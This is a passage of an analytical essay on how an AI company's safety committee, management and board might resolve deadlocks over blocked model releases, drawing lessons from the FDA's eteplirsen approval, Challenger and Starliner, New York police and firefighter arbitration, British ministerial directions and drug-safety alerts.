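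Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre and was two ranks above Unger, agreed that the dystrophin levels were low. But she found no evidence of a threshold below which dystrophin made no difference, and even a few more months of walking would matter a great deal to a patient. She also argued that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to rejecting one that works, a mistake that harms patients. This is the V side of the error calculation, and she was right that an agency can neglect it.

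She also made an argument unrelated to whether the drug worked, telling the appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" because without an approval it could not afford to keep studying this drug and similar ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2015 | Sarepta applies for approval |
| 25 April 2016 | Outside advisers vote 7–6 against accelerated approval |
| 4 May | Woodcock tells the reviewers that she intends to approve |
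| 27 June | Sarepta submits the second study's dystrophin results |
| 14 July | Woodcock completes her decision |
| 18 July | Unger appeals |
| 8 August | The appeal board reports |
| 16 September | The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, lets the decision stand |
| 19 September | The FDA approves the drug |

The appeal board, which Borio chaired, could review only procedure. It found that Unger had been able to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it did not recommend sending the matter back to her. But it pointed out that no formal process at any level had reviewed Unger's scientific objections. It urged Califf to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

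Califf deferred to Woodcock, saying he lacked expertise beyond that of the officials already involved (Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*). He later explained that his decision "ended up being procedural" because he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual products (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)). Both positions are defensible, but together they meant that the appeal produced no independent ruling on the science, even though it took 60 days, longer than the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

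Woodcock's early announcement also discouraged debate. The draft decision she circulated in July contained arguments that some reviewers had never seen. Three people sent comments, and only one questioned her conclusions. Another reviewer told the board that he knew the relevant research well but had kept quiet because he felt she had already decided. Members of a deciding body should therefore not reveal how they intend to vote until the technical reports are finished.

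Later evidence hasn't settled who was right. The FDA required a follow-up study of whether higher doses work better, but not of whether the drug slows the disease, according to BioPharma Dive (2025). The second study treated 79 patients, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register, but was neither randomised nor blinded, so it could provide only weak evidence of a benefit. Two similar Sarepta drugs for other mutations missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial in 2025. This result somewhat supports Unger's position, but Sarepta has still asked the FDA to give both drugs full approval, and a decision is due on 28 February 2027 (BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026)).

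Unger had warned that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked, and Sarepta still listed it under accelerated approval in 2026. An AI company could avoid this by attaching a test to every override, provided the model could fail that test. The resolution would specify what the developer must measure after release, the deadline, and which result would end general access.

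### Challenger and NASA's technical authorities

In 1986, a technical objection failed to reach the people at NASA who made the final decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

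The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final launch decision had not known of the engineers' opposition. The head of engineering at Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, testified that his team had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail. Nobody could have proved that in one evening. A safety committee would be in the same position if the deciding body expected it to prove a model dangerous.

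The commission also showed how much the choice of data mattered. The discussion before the launch had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, it was clear that damage was more common in the cold. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA had these records before the launch, but such records help only if someone has the time and skill to check what a chart leaves out.

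NASA's current safeguards stem more from a later accident, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA (2013) traces its technical authorities and its protection of dissent to the board that investigated Columbia. A technical authority is a specialist who oversees technical standards but doesn't report to the programme's manager. NASA has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health, according to its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). Under an older version of the rules, explained in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, managers had to follow a technical authority's directions on the requirements that authority set, but could ask for a review at a higher level.

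Anyone who believes a decision is against NASA's best interests and important enough for senior managers to review can file a formal dissent. The dissent can rise level by level to the Administrator, who heads the agency. The two sides write a joint paper that gives the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The Administrator is a political appointee, as Califf was, and may know less about the subject than either side, but the joint paper at least narrows the question to what the specialists couldn't settle.

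For risks to human life, NASA also separates the technical judgement from the decision to go ahead. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits, the manager must formally accept it, and the people who will bear it must consent. An AI developer can copy the first two steps but can't ask millions of strangers for their consent, which is one more reason to give the safety committee's objection real weight.

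### The Starliner return decision

In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts could safely come home in Starliner, a new Boeing capsule. The capsule launched on 5 June for a test flight of eight to 14 days, but propulsion problems extended the flight to 93 days, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that a seal had swollen, which could restrict the flow of propellant. They couldn't be sure how the thrusters in orbit would behave on the way home.

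Boeing believed that Starliner could carry its crew safely. NASA's specialists thought the uncertainty was too great, and on 24 August the agency decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. Officials said the recommendation was unanimous within NASA, so the Administrator had no formal dissent to settle. The decision is therefore better evidence that NASA's specialists could resist a contractor than that the agency can resolve an internal deadlock.

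The empty capsule landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was wrong. If the chance of losing the capsule had been 5%, which is too high for a crew, it would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Likewise, if a blocked AI model later turns out to be harmless, that is only weak evidence that the block was unreasonable.

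An independent investigation that began in February 2025 was much less favorable to NASA. According to NASA's summary of the findings, published in February 2026, the causes were hardware failures, gaps in testing and qualification, leadership mistakes and "cultural breakdowns". The report also describes poor communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026). NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia, although nobody was hurt. Byrne (2026) reports that the investigation produced 61 recommendations to follow before Starliner carries another crew.

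NASA had put technical authorities and a dissent procedure in place well over a decade earlier. They may have helped it make a cautious decision about the return, but they hadn't prevented it from launching a crew in a capsule with serious unresolved weaknesses. A company that copies the procedure shouldn't expect it to make up for inadequate testing.

### Equipping the deciding body

A board or an arbitrator needs the same access to the model and the test records that a regulator would need. The FDA learned more about eteplirsen from the re-read images and the supervised laboratory work than it could have from Sarepta's summaries. An AI developer's records may contain millions of lines, so the deciding body also needs someone who can search them.

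That adviser should answer to neither management nor the committee and, like a standing arbitrator, should have clearance before any dispute arises. A deciding body without technical expertise may adopt whatever its adviser recommends. To prevent this, the charter can limit the adviser to factual questions and let both sides reply in writing to the adviser's answers.

Management and the committee should also write a joint paper, like NASA's, that lists the facts they agree on, the points they dispute, and the evidence that would change either side's mind. Any researcher who worked on the tests should be able to attach a dissent that management can't edit, so that a warning like the Thiokol engineers' reaches every member of the deciding body.

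The adviser should estimate the risk, and the deciding body should decide whether to accept it. In the eteplirsen dispute, the phrase "reasonably likely" combined the two steps. Unger and Woodcock agreed that dystrophin had risen slightly, but no regulation set a minimum probability of benefit. If each had estimated that probability and, separately, stated the minimum that would justify approval, Califf could have seen whether they disagreed about biology or about how much uncertainty to tolerate, a question that does not require a scientist.

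At the invented company, the adviser might estimate that another 60 days of restricted access would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 2.5. On the central estimate, waiting is worth more than it costs. The deciding body could still allow the release, but it would have to record that it accepted the extra risk, and it couldn't claim that the tests showed the model to be safe. Technical findings can never be fully separated from value judgments, because the choice of which harms to test for depends on what people care about.

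The right standard of review depends on which body decides. A regulator with its own evaluators can carry out a full review, and so can arbitrators who know the field. Most boards of directors can't, so they should accept the committee's technical findings unless the adviser finds a serious error, and decide for themselves only how much risk the company should take. A conciliation board chaired by a labour judge should do the same.

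This preparation must also fit the timetable. An adviser who already had clearance could read the file in the first week, repeat the most important test in the second and report by about day 15. The board could then vote by day 21. If the adviser still needed clearance, the default rule would probably take effect before the report arrived.

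## Whether overriding becomes routine

A procedure that handles one deadlock well can still weaken a safety committee if management uses it for every release. A company can check for this by measuring overrides as a share of the cases decided, not just counting them over time. For example, the Endangered Species Committee has granted only three exemptions in nearly 50 years, but those were three of the four cases it has ruled on.

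### What to count

Suppose the invented company makes 40 releases in a year, counting updates, and the committee blocks eight of them. Talks settle five of the blocks, and the other three go to the deciding body, which overrides two. Disputes over 7.5% of releases (3 of 40) therefore reach the deciding body, which overrides 25% of all blocks (2 of 8) and 67% of those it rules on (2 of 3). Management and the committee would probably quote different figures for that year.

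The next year the committee blocks two releases. One block goes to the deciding body, which upholds it, so overrides have fallen to zero. The models may have been safer, management may have prepared better, or the committee may have stopped objecting. Readers can't tell which unless the number of blocks per release is reported alongside the number of overrides.

Tracking which product teams repeatedly reach deadlock is also useful. If one team accounts for most of the deadlocks, the problem may be that team and not the procedure. A simpler measure of whether overriding has become routine is how often management announces a launch date before the committee has ruled, because by then management is planning on the assumption that it will win.

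Researchers on labour disputes have studied two ways a settlement procedure can lead to more disputes. In the "chilling effect", the sides bargain less seriously because a third party will decide the matter if they can't agree. In the "narcotic effect", using the procedure once makes them more likely to use it again. A safety committee may also stop blocking releases because it expects to lose. That would reduce the number of disputes, so a company watching only for an increase would miss it.

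### Police and firefighters in New York

New York's Taylor Law of 1967 banned strikes by public employees and offered mediation and fact-finding, in which a neutral third party recommends nonbinding terms. Nearly 40 strikes followed in two years. In 1974 the state made binding arbitration compulsory for deadlocked police and firefighter contracts. The same unions and cities negotiate every few years, so their records can show whether using a procedure makes them more likely to use it again.

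Early evidence from collective bargaining suggested that overriding does become routine. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider reported in 1978 that the share of bargaining units reaching an impasse rose over the first five rounds, from 41% to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65%. Most of the rise happened under fact-finding, so arbitration can't have started it.

*Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures* (Butler and Ehrenberg, 1981) reanalysed the data and found a narcotic effect only in the early years. The effect later reversed, and units that had used the procedure became less likely to use it again.

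One of their tests compares the order of outcomes in units that reached an impasse in exactly two of three rounds. If the procedure is habit-forming, the most common order should be an agreement followed by two impasses, because units that start using it keep using it. If experience with it puts units off, two impasses followed by an agreement should be most common. Over the last three rounds, 23 units in Butler and Ehrenberg's sample had two impasses and then an agreement, while only seven had an agreement and then two impasses.

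Kochan and Baderschneider repeated the test in a reply to Butler and Ehrenberg, using all the units in their own records. They found 11 units with two impasses followed by an agreement and 10 with the opposite order, so the reversal had almost disappeared. Butler and Ehrenberg had left out some units for reasons such as a multi-year contract that was still running. The test also excludes units that reached an impasse every time, such as Buffalo's police and firefighters, and the fuller sample had 37 of those.

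The two pairs of researchers were partly answering different questions. Kochan and Baderschneider used "narcotic effect" for any heavy or repeated reliance on the procedure. Butler and Ehrenberg used it only for reliance caused by past use, because a city and its unions may also use the procedure repeatedly just because they are quarrelsome. *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures* (Chelius and Extejt, 1985) noted that both studies found a positive narcotic effect in the early years.

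If a chief executive goes to the board every time the safety committee blocks a release, the committee loses authority whatever the cause. But a rule designed to stop a habit from forming won't help much if the cause is that the two sides always disagree about risk. There is little later evidence that using arbitration becomes a habit. Currie and Farber, in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, found none in a laboratory experiment and only weak signs of it among teachers in British Columbia.

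### Thirty years later

*The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009), a working paper published in a journal the following year, revisits New York and compares the first three years of arbitration with the period from 1995 to 2007. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Firefighters, 1974–76 | Firefighters, 1995–2007 | Police, 1974–76 | Police, 1995–2007 |
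|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% | 74% | 40% |
| Contracts decided by an award | 26% | 7% | 31% | 9% |
| Awards per impasse | 46% | 25% | 42% | 23% |

This is the best evidence that a binding procedure need not become routine. The two sides reached an impasse less often and settled more of their impasses themselves. No police or firefighter union held a full strike during the period, while teachers, who had no compulsory arbitration, struck 33 times between 1977 and 2007.

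The later figures are uncertain because nobody had counted the negotiations. Kochan and colleagues assumed that a third of the units bargained each year. If only half that many did, all the later shares would double. Awards would then have settled 14% of firefighter contracts and 18% of police ones, still well below the early rates. But 80% of police negotiations would have reached an impasse, slightly more than in the 1970s. The fall in awards is therefore more certain than the fall in impasses. Nobody knows when the decline began, because the state's labour board kept no systematic record for the years in between and a flood destroyed what it had collected.

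It is also unclear why this happened. The parties may have learned what arbitrators would award, but arbitration had also become much slower, which made it less attractive. A company that copied the procedure with a 21-day deadline would remove that deterrent.

Some cities also used arbitration much more often than the average. Buffalo still needed an arbitrator for its police and firefighter contracts nearly every time it negotiated after 1995, and Syracuse and Rochester used arbitration often too. These cities had relied on outside help since the early years of the law, and Kochan and colleagues suggest that financial problems were part of the reason. The average covers several hundred pairs of negotiators, but an AI company has only one, so it might use its deadlock procedure as routinely as Buffalo used arbitration, even if most companies would not.

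### Bargaining in the laboratory

The effect of arbitration is hard to isolate in field studies because places that adopt it differ from places that don't. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the rules. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, published in *Econometrica* in 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had people bargain under several systems and drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution each time. Any difference in the number of disputes therefore had to come from the rules, not from how predictable the arbitrator was.

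Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and the bargainers lost everything if they failed to agree. Under conventional arbitration, they were also rarer when awards varied more, because that made arbitration riskier. Final-offer arbitration, which was supposed to encourage settlement, produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration.

Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, pointed out that participants in that design had learned about the arbitrator in different ways under different systems, which could have affected the results. He gave 48 pairs of students identical information and had each pair bargain for five rounds under each system. Arbitration again increased disputes, and conventional arbitration increased them least. The hybrid that Brams and Merrill had proposed, which in theory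 should bring the two offers together, produced the most disputes. Dickinson attributed this to each side being too optimistic about what the arbitrator would think.

By contrast, in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, Kritikos found that final-offer arbitration only slightly raised the share of negotiations that failed. That share was about 10% without arbitration and one in three under conventional arbitration. The experiments consistently show that conventional arbitration makes negotiators less likely to settle, but their results differ on whether final-offer arbitration avoids this problem.

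*Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) reports the most useful experiment for judging whether overriding becomes a habit. Pairs of students divided 100 chips in each of 12 rounds, always with the same partner. If they failed to agree, half the pairs got nothing. For the other half, an arbitrator awarded each side 45 chips on average, so an even split was always better than a dispute.

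| | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 18% | 7% | 63% |
| Arbitration | 37% | 22% | 40% |

Both groups improved with practice, but pairs with an arbitrator improved more slowly. After a dispute, pairs without arbitration brought their next offers about nine chips closer together, compared with only about two chips for pairs with arbitration. Bolton and Katok suggest that this slower learning is the real narcotic effect. On that view, the falling dispute rates that Butler and Ehrenberg interpreted as a reversal might have fallen even faster without arbitration. The statistical support is moderate, since the difference in learning was significant in two of Bolton and Katok's three main estimates.

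The finding that disputes are more common when they cost less is plausible outside the laboratory, although the experiment involved students dividing chips worth 24 cents each, not a board deciding whether to release a model. The hypothetical company loses $20 million for each day the model is on hold, so a 21-day arbitration costs it $420 million and an 84-day one costs $1.68 billion. The faster ruling is better for any single dispute, but it also gives management less reason to settle the next one.

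A company may still benefit from having a procedure. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, which covers a large national sample of American public-sector contracts, finds that the most working days were lost to strikes where the law provided no explicit framework for bargaining or disputes.

### When the committee stops blocking

A safety committee that has been overridden can simply approve the next model. Blocking a release takes time and uses up goodwill, and some members may fear losing their seats. A union that loses an arbitration, by contrast, will still demand a raise in the next round because its members want one.

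Suppose the committee thinks a fight is worth having only if it expects to prevent at least $500 million of harm. If q is the chance that a block survives, p the chance that it would prevent a disaster, and H the cost of the disaster, the committee blocks when

q × p × H > $500 million

With H at $100 billion and a 90% chance that the block survives, the committee objects whenever p is above about 0.56%. If a run of defeats convinces it that only 30% of blocks survive, it objects only when p is above about 1.7%. A model with a 1% chance of causing a preventable disaster, which the committee would previously have stopped, is then released without an objection.

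The override rate may then fall, because the committee brings only its strongest cases and the deciding body upholds more of them. Readers of the annual figures would see fewer disputes and fewer overrides, and might conclude that the two sides had learned to work together.

### Ministerial directions in Britain

In Britain, the most senior official in each government department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. An official who thinks a minister's plan is improper, unlawful, unworkable or poor value for money must refuse to go ahead without a written order, called a ministerial direction. The minister then takes responsibility. The government normally publishes the letters between them, and Parliament's auditors receive copies.

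Ministerial directions resemble board overrides with compulsory reasons, and publicity has sometimes made them look very bad afterwards. In 2015 ministers directed the Cabinet Office to give £3 million to Kids Company, a charity that closed within weeks. But publicity hasn't kept the number of directions steady. They clustered before the 2010 election, were rare for several years, and jumped in 2020, when the government was setting up pandemic schemes very quickly. Officials could not show that emergency loans to small businesses, or a subsidy for restaurant meals, would be good value for money, so they asked for directions.

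Officials in 2020 were applying a test that almost nothing could pass in a few days, and asking for a direction was the honest thing to do. The jump that year is therefore poor evidence that ministers had stopped respecting them. The cluster before an election is more worrying, because ministers who expect to lose office have less to fear from an audit. An AI company should likewise look at when its overrides happen. Several in the month before a share offering would be more suspicious than several during an emergency in which customers needed a defensive tool.

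A direction also protects the official who asks for it. A safety committee might welcome an override too, since nobody could blame it for the release. The committee, as well as management, could therefore cause a rise in overrides.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors override warnings far more often than ministers do. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click or a short explanation. A systematic review by Poly and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

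Many of these warnings are false alarms, which makes the overrides less worrying. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the hospital and the type of alert. The software may warn about an interaction the doctor already knows about and is monitoring, or an allergy the patient doesn't have.

Doctors may get used to dismissing alerts without reading them. Suppose a ward gets 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and two doctors each override 900. The first reads every alert and dismisses only false alarms, so no patient is harmed. The second dismisses 90% without reading them, including, on average, 45 of the 50 that matter. Both doctors have the same override rate, and 95% of the second doctor's overrides are correct.

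Management could fairly use this record in its own defence. If the deciding body keeps overriding the committee, the committee may be blocking releases without good reason. The solution would then be for the committee to justify its blocks better, rather than for the deciding body to override fewer of them.

The company can partly check whether management is right to override the committee by keeping a record of the committee's predictions. A one-in-a-hundred disaster is too rare to test anyone's judgement, but a block usually rests on smaller predictions that the company can check within weeks. For example, the committee might predict a 70% chance that testers will get past the new filter. If it makes ten such predictions and the testers succeed only twice, the committee is badly calibrated and should raise its standard for blocking. If they succeed seven times and the deciding body still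 overrode most of the blocks, the deciding body is probably at fault.

The company should check management's predictions in the same way. It should also check some of the releases the committee approved, because a committee can make its blocks look accurate by objecting only to obvious dangers.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Disputes that reach a ruling aren't typical. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why for lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If both sides can see who will win, they settle and save the cost of a trial, so the cases that go to trial are the close ones. When both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of those cases, whichever side the law favours.

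Suppose the invented company's committee blocks 100 releases over several years, and the deciding body is sympathetic to the committee. Management accepts 60 of the blocks because it would lose if they went to a ruling, and the committee withdraws another 30 because it would lose on those. The deciding body rules on the remaining ten and overrides five.

Now consider the case where a new deciding body favours management and both sides notice. Management accepts only 30 blocks, the committee withdraws 60, and the remaining ten close cases again produce five overrides.

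| | Sympathetic to the committee | Favours management |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that management accepts | 60 | 30 |
| Blocks that the committee withdraws | 30 | 60 |
| Overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Blocked models released | 35 | 65 |

The override rate is 5% of blocks and 50% of rulings in both columns, yet nearly twice as many blocked models are released in the second. An outsider would have to know how the other 90 blocks ended to notice the change. Real deadlocks would not divide so neatly, especially since management usually has more money at stake in a ruling than the committee does.

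The same thing happened with wages in New York's police contracts. Between 2001 and 2006, negotiated and arbitrated raises were almost identical, at between 3.3% and 3.6%. The Empire Center, a think tank critical of the law, argues in *Police and fire pay keep rising, benefits sticky under arbitration* that local officials accepted terms they would otherwise have resisted because they knew what an arbitrator would award. It also suggests that this made contracts more generous, which is doubtful because Kochan and colleagues found that police pay grew no faster in states with arbitration in the 1990s. But the Empire Center is surely right that arbitration can shape contracts that are settled without it.

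OpenAI's record is much smaller. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, so management overrode neither request. Two requests are too few to show much. Even if management resisted 60% of such requests, it would let two in a row pass about one time in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). Outsiders also don't know how many releases the committee approved.

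The lack of pushback may well mean agreement, but the committee may also have asked only for what it expected to get, or the hard cases may never have reached it, as with Microsoft's early trial of GPT-4. The company's records could help distinguish these explanations. If the committee's minutes list objections it considered and dropped, someone could ask why. Comparing every model that outsiders used with every model the committee reviewed would expose a bypass. OpenAI has to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain asked in September that the first one disclose when and how the committee had used its powers. Dates would help, but the number of releases the committee reviewed would be more informative.

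### Testing the remedies

Publishing the reasons for each override is the easiest remedy. Ministerial directions suggest that it won't prevent a surge of overrides under pressure, but it does leave a record that auditors and journalists can use. It could also lead to more disputes, because published rulings make the next ruling easier to predict, and Ashenfelter and colleagues found more disputes in their experiments when awards were more predictable. But New York's unions and cities had decades of awards to study and took fewer disputes to arbitration. New York's experience is closer to the real situation than the experiments are, and the company needs the reasons anyway to judge whether its committee is well calibrated.

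Raising the vote threshold after each override makes the next one harder. At the invented company, the first override in a year might need five of the nine votes and the second six. If each of the six directors outside the committee independently favours release 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, management wins the first vote 66% of the time and the second 26%. Its chance of winning both is 17%, compared with 43% if each override needed only five votes.

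The case for requiring a higher threshold for a second override is weaker than it seems. The requirement makes most sense if one override makes directors more willing to override again, and there is little evidence that it does. If the two sides simply disagree about risk, the higher threshold makes the second decision depend on when it comes up instead of on its merits. A mistaken block would be harder to correct in November, after one override, than in February, before any. The better reason for a high threshold is that some directors are loyal to the chief executive, but that is just as true of the first vote.

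A yearly cap on overrides has the same fault in a cruder form. With one override a year, management would save it for the release worth most to the company, which may be the most capable and most dangerous model. After that, management couldn't override any block until January, and each mistaken 60-day block would cost $1.2 billion. If most blocks were false alarms, as many drug alerts are, the cap would prevent management from overriding those too. The company could instead have a second override within 12 months trigger an outside inquiry into both the committee and the deciding body, without preventing a third.

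Automatic outside review after every override is more promising, because the reviewer could check, perhaps six months after the release, whether the committee's predictions or management's had come true, which a raw count of overrides doesn't show. The review might also help the two sides learn from disputes, which pairs with an arbitrator did slowly in Bolton and Katok's experiment. But overrides are a selected set of cases, so the review should also include a random sample of the blocks that the committee withdrew and the releases it approved, and committee members should be able to speak to the reviewer in private. Otherwise the review would miss a committee that had given up objecting.

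Expiry can apply to a single override or to the whole procedure. The board procedure already makes each override expire, but this does little to prevent repeat use because management can ask for another. Expiry of the whole procedure has a good precedent in New York, where arbitration began as a three-year experiment. Researchers interviewed the parties, collected the impasse records and timed their report for the legislature's debate over extending the law. A charter could make the override power lapse after three years unless the board and the committee both vote to renew it. That would give the committee a strong position in the renewal talks, so management would want the charter to include a fallback if the talks fail, such as a one-year extension on the old terms.

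Adding a step before the binding decision may do more than any limit on overrides. The IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of research on workplace disputes, recommends a non-binding stage such as mediation because it reduces unrealistic expectations, and cites laboratory tests that support it. If Dickinson is right that optimism causes many disputes, a mediator who tells each side privately how weak its case is could prevent some of them. At the invented company, five days of mediation would cost $100 million if the model were on hold, which would be worth spending for a one-in-four chance of avoiding a 21-day arbitration.
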